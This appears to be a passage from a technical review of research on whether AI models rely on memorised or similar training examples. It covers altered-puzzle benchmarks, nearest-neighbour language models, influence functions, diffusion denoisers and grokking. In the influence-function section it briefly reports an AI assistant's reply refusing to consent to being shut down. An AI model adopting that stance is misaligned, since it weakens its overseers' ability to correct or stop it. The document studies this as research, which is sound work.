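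*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) shows how common these errors were. It tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The leading models solved nearly all the originals, but the best score on the variants was 60%, from OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o scored 30%, and the five open-weight models scored between 22% and 50%.

In one variant, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and all set off clockwise, so they cannot collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered that the probability of a collision is ¾. That is correct for the original puzzle, in which each ant picks a direction at random, because only two of the eight combinations of directions avoid a collision. The variant says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and one model explicitly reinterpreted this as picking a direction at random. The clumsy wording may have encouraged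 the error.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Most of the problems are at elementary-school level. In one pair, the original problem has two cars 300 km apart driving towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

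Across 23 models, some run both with and without extended thinking, scores averaged 52 percentage points lower on the altered text problems than on the originals. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 86% to 23%. The models did even worse on altered problems with no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance. None of the nine models in the main comparison recognised more than 14% of these as unsolvable.

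On the image pairs, many of them based on famous optical illusions, scores averaged 35 points lower for the altered versions than for the originals. OpenAI's models were more likely than others to name the illusion in their answers. GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any model on the originals, at 91%, but its 18% on the altered versions was among the lowest. As with the memorised riddles, identifying the familiar example helped models answer the original problems but made errors more likely on the altered ones.

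### Falls in accuracy with other explanations

A model might treat a small change to a famous problem as a typo and answer what the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by guaranteeing in the prompt that the problem was correct and asking for a strictly literal answer. The average gap between original and altered problems narrowed only from 52 to 47 points, so typo correction can explain only a small part of it, unless the models ignored the guarantee.

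An answer key can also make a plausible answer look like an error. In one PHANTOM RECALL variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues judged answers only by whether they matched the key, so any other plausible explanation was marked wrong.

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) altered multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. It tested 16 models on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and 950 from a private set of Spanish university entrance exams. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on the private set, with falls ranging from 10% to 93% across models.

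Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that models rely on recall. But the change makes the task harder, because a model has to reject three options instead of recognising one. They also point out that "none of the others" is usually wrong when it appears in exams, so a model may have learned to avoid it. That would explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 66% to 9% on MMLU. A model that could no longer use a memorised answer should still get at least the 25% expected from random guessing.

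The private questions help distinguish these explanations, because the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Accuracy on them still halved. Memorised questions may account for the slightly larger fall on MMLU, but most of the effect must have another cause. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a later account by the same researchers, reports that accuracy fell much less in recent models trained for reasoning, and that a model's size did not reliably predict how much its accuracy fell.

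In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) controlled for other explanations more thoroughly. They used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. Experts respelled each language by swapping its letters in ways that preserved the rules. In Turkish, for example, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowel before it, so vowels that behave alike had to stay paired. With up to six respellings per problem, the benchmark has 6,995 question parts.

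The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the respelled versions. Unfamiliar spelling might make a problem harder for anyone, so the researchers gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a respelled version. The respelling lowered people's scores by 5.7 percentage points. On the same six problems, it lowered the models' average score by 8.6 points, but models trained to reason dropped by 5.8 points, about the same as people.

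Respelling could also break words into tokens that a model handles badly. In a small experiment with one multilingual model, making it process each letter separately did not raise its scores, which counts against this explanation. Memorised answers can't explain the whole drop either, because scores fell by a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that the organisers had not yet published online.

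Respelling a problem probably mainly stops a model from using what it already knows of the language. Scores on a Finnish and a Japanese problem fell by an average of 59 points, and GPT-4o could translate a sentence into Welsh even when the researchers removed the examples needed to work it out. Without that knowledge, the model scores lower on the respelled problem, but it doesn't fall back on a well-known wrong answer, as it does when it gives an altered riddle the answer to the familiar one.

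### When the familiar answer is out of date

A familiar answer can also become wrong because the world changes after training. Under the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a non-zero constant. A counterexample appeared in July 2026. Models trained earlier had learned that the conjecture was open, and their training data probably also included reports of failed attempts to settle it.

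Soon afterwards, a blogger gave the counterexample to 14 models without web search. The prompt came from a user who thought they had found it themselves. It included the formula, the determinant of −2 and three points that the map sends to the same place, so a model could check everything by calculation.

Seven models confirmed the counterexample. Five rejected it, wrongly arguing that the determinant was not constant. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed the counterexample was already known and asked for more information, and the last model ran out of space before answering. In a second version of the prompt, the user said the formula had appeared when their cat walked across the keyboard. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had confirmed the result the first time, replied that the conjecture remained a major open problem and that the formula needed careful checking.

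Asking whether the conjecture is open is a case of concept shift, because the correct answer changed and a model without new information can only give the old one. The algebra needed to check the formula did not change. The five rejections might come from the expectation that such claims are false, or from ordinary mistakes in a long calculation. The trial cannot distinguish these causes because it had no equally long calculation without a famous conjecture attached. A model can find out whether the conjecture is still open by searching the web. In a separate conversation, Claude Fable 5 looked up the news and found that it had itself been used to discover the counterexample.

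### What warnings and extended thinking change

Warnings in the prompt help, but only partly. When Yan and colleagues asked for a literal answer, o1's score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 41%. When they also showed it the original problem and its solution as an example, the score rose to 49%. On the problems with no solution, the warning and an example of another unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%.

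The warning also cut Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Models given the warning often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem had not defined fairness. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues raised the five open-weight models' scores by 5 to 10 points with a longer prompt that told them to read the puzzle twice, make no unstated assumptions and check the answer.

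The effect of extended thinking depends on the task. The table compares the same models with less and more of it.

| Test and model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench altered text problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 25% |
| RoR-Bench altered text problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21% | 24% |
| Respelled linguistics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 44% |
| Respelled linguistics problems, o3-mini | 13% | 31% |

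The linguistics problems require many steps, and extra reasoning lets a model work through them. The altered RoR-Bench problems need little work once a model has taken the changed condition into account. If its reasoning starts from the familiar solution, more steps may only continue the wrong approach.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of this in models' written reasoning. One problem described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and then calculated the Fibonacci numbers, the solution to a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits. Another problem stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model dismissed the statement as a typo.

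The researchers then compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy barely changed until this share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. The share tended to grow as the reasoning got longer in reasoning models, but not consistently in models without reasoning training.

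They also compared Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained for long reasoning, on altered competition problems. When the early reasoning had correctly taken in the new condition, Qwen2.5 answered correctly 59% of the time on one set and QwQ 49%. On a second set, the figures were 56% and 48%. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so this is at most suggestive evidence that long reasoning lowered accuracy.

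Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report higher scores for thinking models, such as 60% for o3 against 30% for GPT-4o, but these are different models, so the gap could have other causes. An informal test gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same models with thinking on and off. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks asked chatbots in May 2026 whether to walk or drive to a carwash 100 feet away to clean a dirty car. The car has to be at the carwash, but the short distance suggests walking. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in identical words. With thinking on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving.

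Each result comes from a single run of one question. Thinking did not help every model, and Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes. In April, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning, but then labelled the question a riddle and recommended walking. By May, after an update, it still labelled the question a riddle but kept the right answer.

Newer models can also improve without extended thinking. On the altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86%, compared with 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse than several weaker models on the same questions. All these models were released by mid-2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often models from late 2026 make the same mistake.

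## How much trained models rely on similar training examples

A model that answers an altered riddle with the original solution is relying on a similar training example. Such errors are easy to notice, but they do not show how much a model relies on similar examples when it answers correctly. Researchers have studied this reliance by adding a nearest-neighbour lookup to language models, tracing outputs back to training text, and comparing image generators with a formula that averages their training images.

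### A language model with a nearest-neighbour lookup

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built the kNN language model by adding a lookup to a trained transformer without changing its weights. They ran the transformer over its training text, Wikitext-103 (103 million tokens of Wikipedia), and stored one entry per token. Each entry pairs the model's representation of the preceding text, a list of 1,024 numbers, with the token that came next.

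To predict a new token, the program finds the k stored representations closest to the current one. It gives each neighbour a weight of e^(−d), where d is the squared distance, adds up the weights for each next token and divides by the total. This is a Gaussian kernel smoother over k neighbours, with tokens as the labels. The program then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

p = a · p_kNN + (1 − a) · p_model

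On Wikitext-103, a = 0.25 worked best. Suppose the three nearest contexts are at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, and their next tokens are "Oliver", "Oliver" and "Great". The lookup gives "Oliver" a probability of 91%. If the model gives it 20%, the mixture gives it 38%. If none of the neighbours is followed by the correct token, the mixture gives that token three quarters of the model's probability, which adds about 0.29 to the loss.

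Language models are usually measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's loss is the same as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. The lookup lowered perplexity on test articles from 18.65 to 16.12, using only text on which the model had already trained. Adding a second lookup over earlier text in the same test article gave the best result, 15.79.

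The gain from adding this kind of lookup suggests that the trained transformer was not simply a nearest-neighbour predictor in its own representation, since such a predictor would have gained little. The representation still mattered, because mixing in a model that only counts short word sequences improved perplexity by just 0.2.

The lookup could replace training on some of the data. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, compared with 15.17 for one trained on about 3 billion. Giving the first model a lookup over all 3 billion tokens lowered its perplexity to 13.73.

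### Why the lookup helps

Khandelwal and colleagues found that the cases where the lookup helped most typically involved rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested this explanation on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the stored text, the lookup on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the model did. Most rare tokens did not appear among the neighbours, because their contexts are scattered among those of other tokens. The two findings are compatible, because the lookup can help a great deal with some rare patterns and still make predictions of rare tokens worse on average. But rare tokens do not explain the lookup's overall gain.

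Memorisation does not seem to explain the lookup's gain either. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) trained a copy of a language model until it overfitted the training text, but mixing its predictions with the original model's brought no improvement. They recovered about 55% of the gain without storing any examples, by training a second output layer on the representation that the lookup uses. Approximate search, which misses some true nearest neighbours, also gave a lower perplexity (19.17) than exact search (19.74). Much of the benefit therefore came from a second way of making predictions from the network's representation, and finding the exact nearest neighbours was not essential.

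Xu and colleagues also suspected that the model's last layer could not express the distributions that the lookup produced. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) ruled this out in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*. For each prediction, they searched for an input to the last layer that would reproduce the mixture's output. The resulting predictions had a perplexity of 16.76, about the same as the mixture's 16.92 and well below the model's 20.13. The last layer could therefore make the better predictions, but the earlier layers did not give it the right input.

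Chiang and colleagues propose that training text often contains irrelevant details that a model fails to ignore. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sentences about 500 invented villagers, each of which described the villager before giving a child's name. When they left out the description, the model gave the correct names much lower probabilities than a perfect learner would, and the lookup raised those probabilities. Replacing the lookup with a small trained network reduced perplexity on these sentences from 17.69 to 10.76, but the network did worse than the lookup on Wikipedia text. The researchers say it is still not fully clear why the lookup works.

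*MLP Memory* (2025) also replaces the lookup with a small network trained to imitate the lookup's output. A fixed set of weights can therefore do at least part of what a store of examples does.

### Retrieval helps recall more than reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added lookups to three open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. The lookups brought small, uneven gains on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but lowered scores on most reasoning tests. For example, Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% when the lookup used a store of general text.

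To check whether the lookup had failed to find the right entries, the researchers made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Model alone | With lookup | Correct answer always among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 55.8 | 53.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 23.6 | 24.0 | 46.4 |
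| HotpotQA (facts from two passages) | 25.1 | 24.5 | 49.9 |

Better retrieval would help a lot, but scores on two of the tests stayed below 50 even when the answer was available. One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The neighbours supplied actors from *Stargate SG-1*, which meets only one of the two conditions. Each lookup finds contexts that resemble the current text, but the mixture formula does not combine facts from different neighbours.

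Retrieval can help with grammar if the retrieved neighbours share the right property. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested whether models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one. For relative clauses made up of rare words, GPT-2 XL was correct in 41% of cases without retrieval and 70% with it. For those made up of common words, retrieval raised accuracy from 89% to 95%.

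Neighbours with the same sentence structure accounted for most of the benefit. Randomly chosen examples with the right structure helped at least as much as the most similar examples with a different structure, and retrieving examples by word meaning alone mostly didn't help or made results worse. Which examples count as similar therefore depends on the task, even when the model and stored text are the same.

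### Influence functions

A lookup shows what happens when a model gets access to similar examples. Influence functions estimate which examples an ordinary model already depends on. They use a single trained model to estimate how its outputs would change if one example were removed and the model were trained again. Retraining for each of millions of documents would take far too much compute.

Suppose a training example z gets a little extra weight ε in the loss. The weights that minimise the loss then shift slightly, and so does any output f. The influence of z on f is the rate of this change:

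influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇f and ∇ℓ(z) are the gradients of the output and of the example's loss, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Like the path kernel, the formula compares gradients, but it does so only once, at the end of training, and gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply.

The one-weight model ŷ = wx can serve as a check. Its two training examples, x = 1 with label 2 and x = 3 with label 6, give w = 2 and a Hessian of 10. If a new example at x = 1 has label 4, the gradient of its loss is −4, so w rises at a rate of 0.4 per unit of ε. Adding a third example to a set of two corresponds to ε = ½, so the estimate for w is 2.2, and the estimated output at x = 100 rises from 200 to 220. Retraining from scratch gives an output of 218.2.

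The two original examples each have zero influence, because the model fits them exactly and their gradients are zero. Removing either one would leave w at 2, since the other is enough to determine it. But together they determine the output completely, so a model can depend entirely on a group of examples even when each one has low influence.

The formula needs further approximations in a large network, because the Hessian is far too big to compute and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In such models, the formula estimates what happens if the weights adapt to an example while staying close to their trained values.

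### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down to the training passages that most influenced it. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or no connection in meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages shared few words with the reply but had a related theme. In the most influential one, a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert.

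The researchers observed the same shift with scale in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. But for simple facts, passages containing the fact often ranked near the top for models of every size. The researchers examined only selected outputs and searched only part of the training text.

The influence was also spread across many passages. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For eight queries to the largest model, adding another copy of a passage rarely raised the log-probability of the whole reply by more than 0.1, an increase of about 10% in its probability. This is evidence against the models copying their replies from a handful of passages.

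This similarity can depend on the order of phrases. In one result, a training passage had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero, even though both versions contained the same information.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared how training documents influence models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematics problems. For each question, they ranked five million documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and searched the top 500 for the answer.

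| Share of questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or formulas for computing slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. For factual questions, a document's influence on one answer was mostly uncorrelated with its influence on others.

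Superficial similarity could produce this pattern, since questions of one type look alike, so the researchers repeated the test with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. They mostly found no correlation. They also checked whether the answers were missing from the five million documents, which were a small sample of the training data. They found answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that did not rank near the top.

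These results are good evidence that the models did not look up whole solutions. They are weaker evidence that the models used a general rule, because a worked example with different numbers is still similar to the problem being solved. The tasks were also easy enough that the models solved them at least 80% of the time.

### How reliable tracing is

Several studies have since tested the tracing methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this partly to errors in the approximations, and partly to the possibility that a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

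In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. With one document per fact, the attribution method EK-FAC recovered 70% of the correct documents, and another method, TRAK, recovered about 90%. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC recovered 45% and TRAK below 10%. A simple search for matching words did well throughout.

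Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. At p = 0.99 this factor is 0.01, so a token the model has learned well adds little to the gradient, just as the two fitted examples had no influence in the one-weight model. They removed the factor by using −ln[p/(1 − p)] as the loss, and scored each document using only its highest-scoring tokens. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

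This weakens one part of the argument by Ruis and colleagues, who used EK-FAC with the usual loss. A document stating that 7 − 4 = 3 could rank low because the model already predicts the 3 with near certainty. The correlation between questions of the same type is stronger evidence because it does not depend on finding such documents.

Retraining is a more direct check, and it is practical with small models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained models with 67 million weights on Wikipedia and studied 15 points of grammar. One test is whether a model gives a higher probability to "themselves" than to "herself" at the end of "Most adults who left Victoria noticed". For each point, the researchers set aside sentences that contained the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained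 the model.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every point of grammar and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test items lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test items than random sentences did, but they at least partly met the structural conditions of the construction at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

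The models therefore depended on similar examples, and the similarity was more in structure than in wording. The largest drops mostly involved constructions that the models had not learned well in the first place, so the effect may be smaller for what they had learned well.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces circuits inside a language model, rather than its outputs, back to training data, and uses interventions to check that this data affects how the circuits form.

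### The best possible denoiser

Diffusion models, a type of image generator, allow a more exact comparison because a formula gives the output that would minimise their training loss. They learn to remove noise from images. In training, a program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the original image.

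Suppose the training set consists of the images x₁, …, x_N. A noisy picture x could have come from any of them, with a probability proportional to

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

For squared error the best single answer is the mean, so the output with the lowest loss is the average of the training images with these weights:

D(x, σ) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is again a Gaussian kernel smoother, with the noise level as its width and whole images as its labels. At high noise the weights are nearly equal, so the output is close to the mean of all the training images, while at low noise the closest image gets almost all the weight.

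In high dimensions, noise can be large in each value and still count as "low". Take two images with 3,072 values each, on a scale from 0 to 1, that differ by 0.1 in every value. Their squared distance is about 31. If σ is 1, ten times the difference in each value, a noisy copy of one image still typically gives that image about 5 million times the weight of the other. At σ = 100 the two weights are almost equal.

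To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps, lowering σ each time. If the network reached the lowest possible training loss, it would compute D exactly, and the process could only end at one of the training images.

### Why real generators make new images

Trained generators produce new images, so they must differ from the exact minimiser. To match it, a network would have to store every training image in its weights and switch abruptly from one to another as the noisy input changed. Gradient descent tends to find functions that vary slowly, which makes such switches less likely, and a large training set leaves less capacity for each image.

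Whether a diffusion model copies its training images depends on how many it was trained on. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on separate sets of photographs. Networks trained on small sets reproduced their training images. When the sets were large enough, both networks in a pair generated nearly the same picture from the same noise, which copying individual photographs can't explain because the two had no training images in common.

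The path kernel also applies to these models. Guo and colleagues point out that the network receives the noise level as an input, so the corrections it learns at one level mainly affect its outputs at similar levels. Training near σ = 0.1, where copying helps most, does not necessarily determine what the network does at σ = 10, where the broad layout of a picture is set.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, propose a more specific account. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends mainly on the patch of the image around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position. They derived the denoiser with the lowest loss under these restrictions. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of every training image, weights the training patches by distance as before, and averages their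 central pixels.

A generated picture can then be a mosaic of patches from different training images. If a picture had 16 independent regions and each could come from any of 50,000 images, there would be about 10^75 combinations. The true number is lower because neighbouring patches must match where they overlap. The theory may also explain why generated figures sometimes have extra limbs, since no small patch includes enough of the picture to show how many limbs a figure has.

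The formula uses only the training images and a patch size for each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli fitted to trained networks. They ran the formula and a trained network from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. For purely convolutional networks on small images, the formula typically explained more than 90% of the variation in the networks' pictures. For a network that also used attention, which links distant parts of a picture, it explained about three quarters on CIFAR-10.

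This is strong evidence that simple generators recombine local pieces of their training images, but it is less clear that the architecture is the reason. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the best linear denoiser, which has no built-in restriction to patches, also relies mainly on nearby pixels. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so they are the most useful for removing noise. A formula based on these correlations matched trained networks better than the patch formula did.

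### Neighbour measures and unfamiliar queries

Most of these measurements use familiar kinds of input, so they apply only partly to out-of-distribution queries. The kNN language model is the easiest case, because its distances show how well the stored text covers a query. But its lookup probabilities always add up to 1, so with a fixed mixture the neighbours have the same total weight in the prediction however far away they are. When Geng and colleagues gave Llama 2 a store of mathematics textbooks, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.63 to 11.33. A store that matches the new text lowers perplexity instead. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave their Wikipedia model a store of books, its perplexity on new books fell from 34.84 to 20.47, still well above the 11.89 of a model trained on books.

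An influence score does not measure whether an answer is correct. In the one-weight model, the calculation at x = 100 is the same whether the true target is 2x, which makes the output of 200 correct, or a curve that bends away from 2x after x = 3. Low scores for every document are also ambiguous. The model may have drawn a little from millions of examples, or the query may depend on directions in the weights that training hardly affected. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss large reorganisations of a network's representation during training, because it describes only small changes around the final weights.

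How much image generators rely on similar training examples depends on whether the examples are whole images or patches. At low noise, the exact minimiser returns the nearest training image for any query, like 1-NN. The patch formula does the same for each patch, so an image unlike any training image can still be made of patches that closely match training patches. Similarly, a calculation unlike any in the training text may consist of steps that each resemble steps in that text. Distinguishing this recombination from use of a rule requires inputs on which the two give different answers.

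## Rules that hold far from the training examples

In addition modulo 7, the examples most similar to an input always have a different answer. You add two numbers between 0 and 6 and keep the remainder after dividing by 7, so (3, 5) gives 1. Suppose a training set contains all 49 pairs except (3, 5). The pairs (3, 4) and (2, 5) look similar to it, but both give 0. None of the 12 pairs that share a number with (3, 5) in the same position gives 1, because changing only one number always changes the remainder.

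Networks usually receive each number as a list of seven entries, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 elsewhere. In this encoding, the 12 pairs that match (3, 5) in one position are all equally close to it, and the other 36 are all equally far. Each of the six wrong answers has two examples among the close pairs and five among the far ones. The right answer has six examples, all far. A kernel smoother would get (3, 5) right only if a far example had more than twice the weight of a close one, which is impossible if weight falls with distance.

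Neural networks can still learn the task from part of the table. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the discovery to Power and colleagues, who trained small transformers on tasks of this kind in 2022. The networks first fitted all their training examples but did badly on the held-out ones. Much later in training, they began to answer the held-out examples correctly too. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

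### The algorithm inside the network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, worked out how such a transformer computes its answers. The network treats numbers as angles. For addition modulo p, it uses a few frequencies w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, and computes in three steps:

1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way.
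2. It combines them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and similarly for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies.

The score is highest when c equals a + b up to a multiple of p. With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 0 to 6 are marks on a clock face, 51.4° apart. The angles for 3 and 5, 154.3° and 257.1°, add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, while its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62. Adding the frequencies k = 2 and k = 3 raises the right answer's score to 3 and gives every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

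Nanda and colleagues found that the output layer relied mainly on ten directions, the cosines and sines of five frequencies. When they replaced parts of the network with the formulas above, its performance did not suffer and sometimes improved, which is strong evidence that the network was using this algorithm.

The algorithm forms gradually. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that its parts are in place before performance on held-out pairs suddenly improves, and that the improvement comes as the network loses the memorised answers that interfere with the algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes one circuit that generalises and another that memorises.

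Other networks solve the same task differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reviews a second algorithm, called "Pizza" in contrast to this "Clock", and extends the analysis to multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can change which algorithm a network learns. The angle method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features of the same kind in an image generator that had learned to add pictures of numbers.

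### What a kernel has to learn

The path-kernel identity still holds for these networks, because it compares gradients rather than inputs. In the idealised algorithm, the gradient with respect to the output weights consists of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These values are identical for (3, 5) and (2, 6), which have the same sum but no number in common. With all three frequencies, the similarity of these two pairs is 3, while that of (3, 5) and (3, 4) is −0.5. The nearest examples by this measure all have the right answer, but they are nearest only because the network computes the sum.

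A kernel chosen before training cannot adapt in this way. Mohamadi and colleagues studied kernels that treat all the numbers alike, as a network with random initial weights does. Nothing in such a network distinguishes the input for 3 from the input for 4, so randomly renaming the numbers would leave the table exactly as hard to learn. A fixed kernel has to work for all the scrambled tables, and with n examples it has only n coefficients to adjust.

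Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a kernel method of this kind needs a fixed fraction of all p² pairs, however large p is. With fewer pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The theorem does not rule out correct classification, because a model can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score.

They also proved that networks can do better once they leave the kernel regime. If a network fits its training pairs with a large margin relative to its largest weight, about p^(5/3) examples are enough, leaving out constants and logarithms. For p = 113, this is about 2,600 of the 12,769 pairs. In their experiments, the gradient similarities hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights shortened the delay before generalisation and could remove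 it.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) points out that a learner with the rule built in would need almost no data. The network has to learn the rule from examples, and what it learns applies only to numbers that appeared in training. If the number 6 never appeared, its input weights would keep their random initial values, and the network would have no learned angle for it.

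### Matching the structure of the target

Rocha and colleagues identify two conditions for a learned rule to hold far from the training data. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the data must distinguish the target from the other functions the network can represent. A ReLU network trained on |x| meets both conditions if its training range includes the corner at zero, and it then extrapolates with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not continue the pattern, because the training data don't show where the other corners are.

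Multiplication shows how much the choice of architecture matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) arranges two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds the product of one bit from each number. Repeated steps move the values diagonally into a single column and carry any excess to the next place. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the totals in that column are 1, 2 and 1. Carrying turns these into 1001, which is 9 in binary.

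Each cell's next value depends only on its immediate neighbours, so a small network can compute one step and apply it to every cell. Wei trained a network with 321 weights on numbers of two to six bits and rounded its output to whole numbers after every step. The network multiplied all the sampled pairs correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits. Five other networks, including two transformers, also learned the single step perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it.

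Taken as a whole, the longer problems are far from the training data, but their individual steps are close to it. Under Wei's rule, cells outside the column contain only 0 or 1, and those in the column never exceed 3. The same few local patterns therefore occur at every length, and short numbers can contain nearly all of them. Wei also trained on random intermediate states, which adds variety. But Wei supplied much of the solution by choosing the grid, the local connections and the rounding, and by using the correct rule to generate the training steps.

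This is harder with general architectures. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers struggle to add binary numbers longer than those in training unless given hints about each digit's position.

### Chain of thought under controlled shifts

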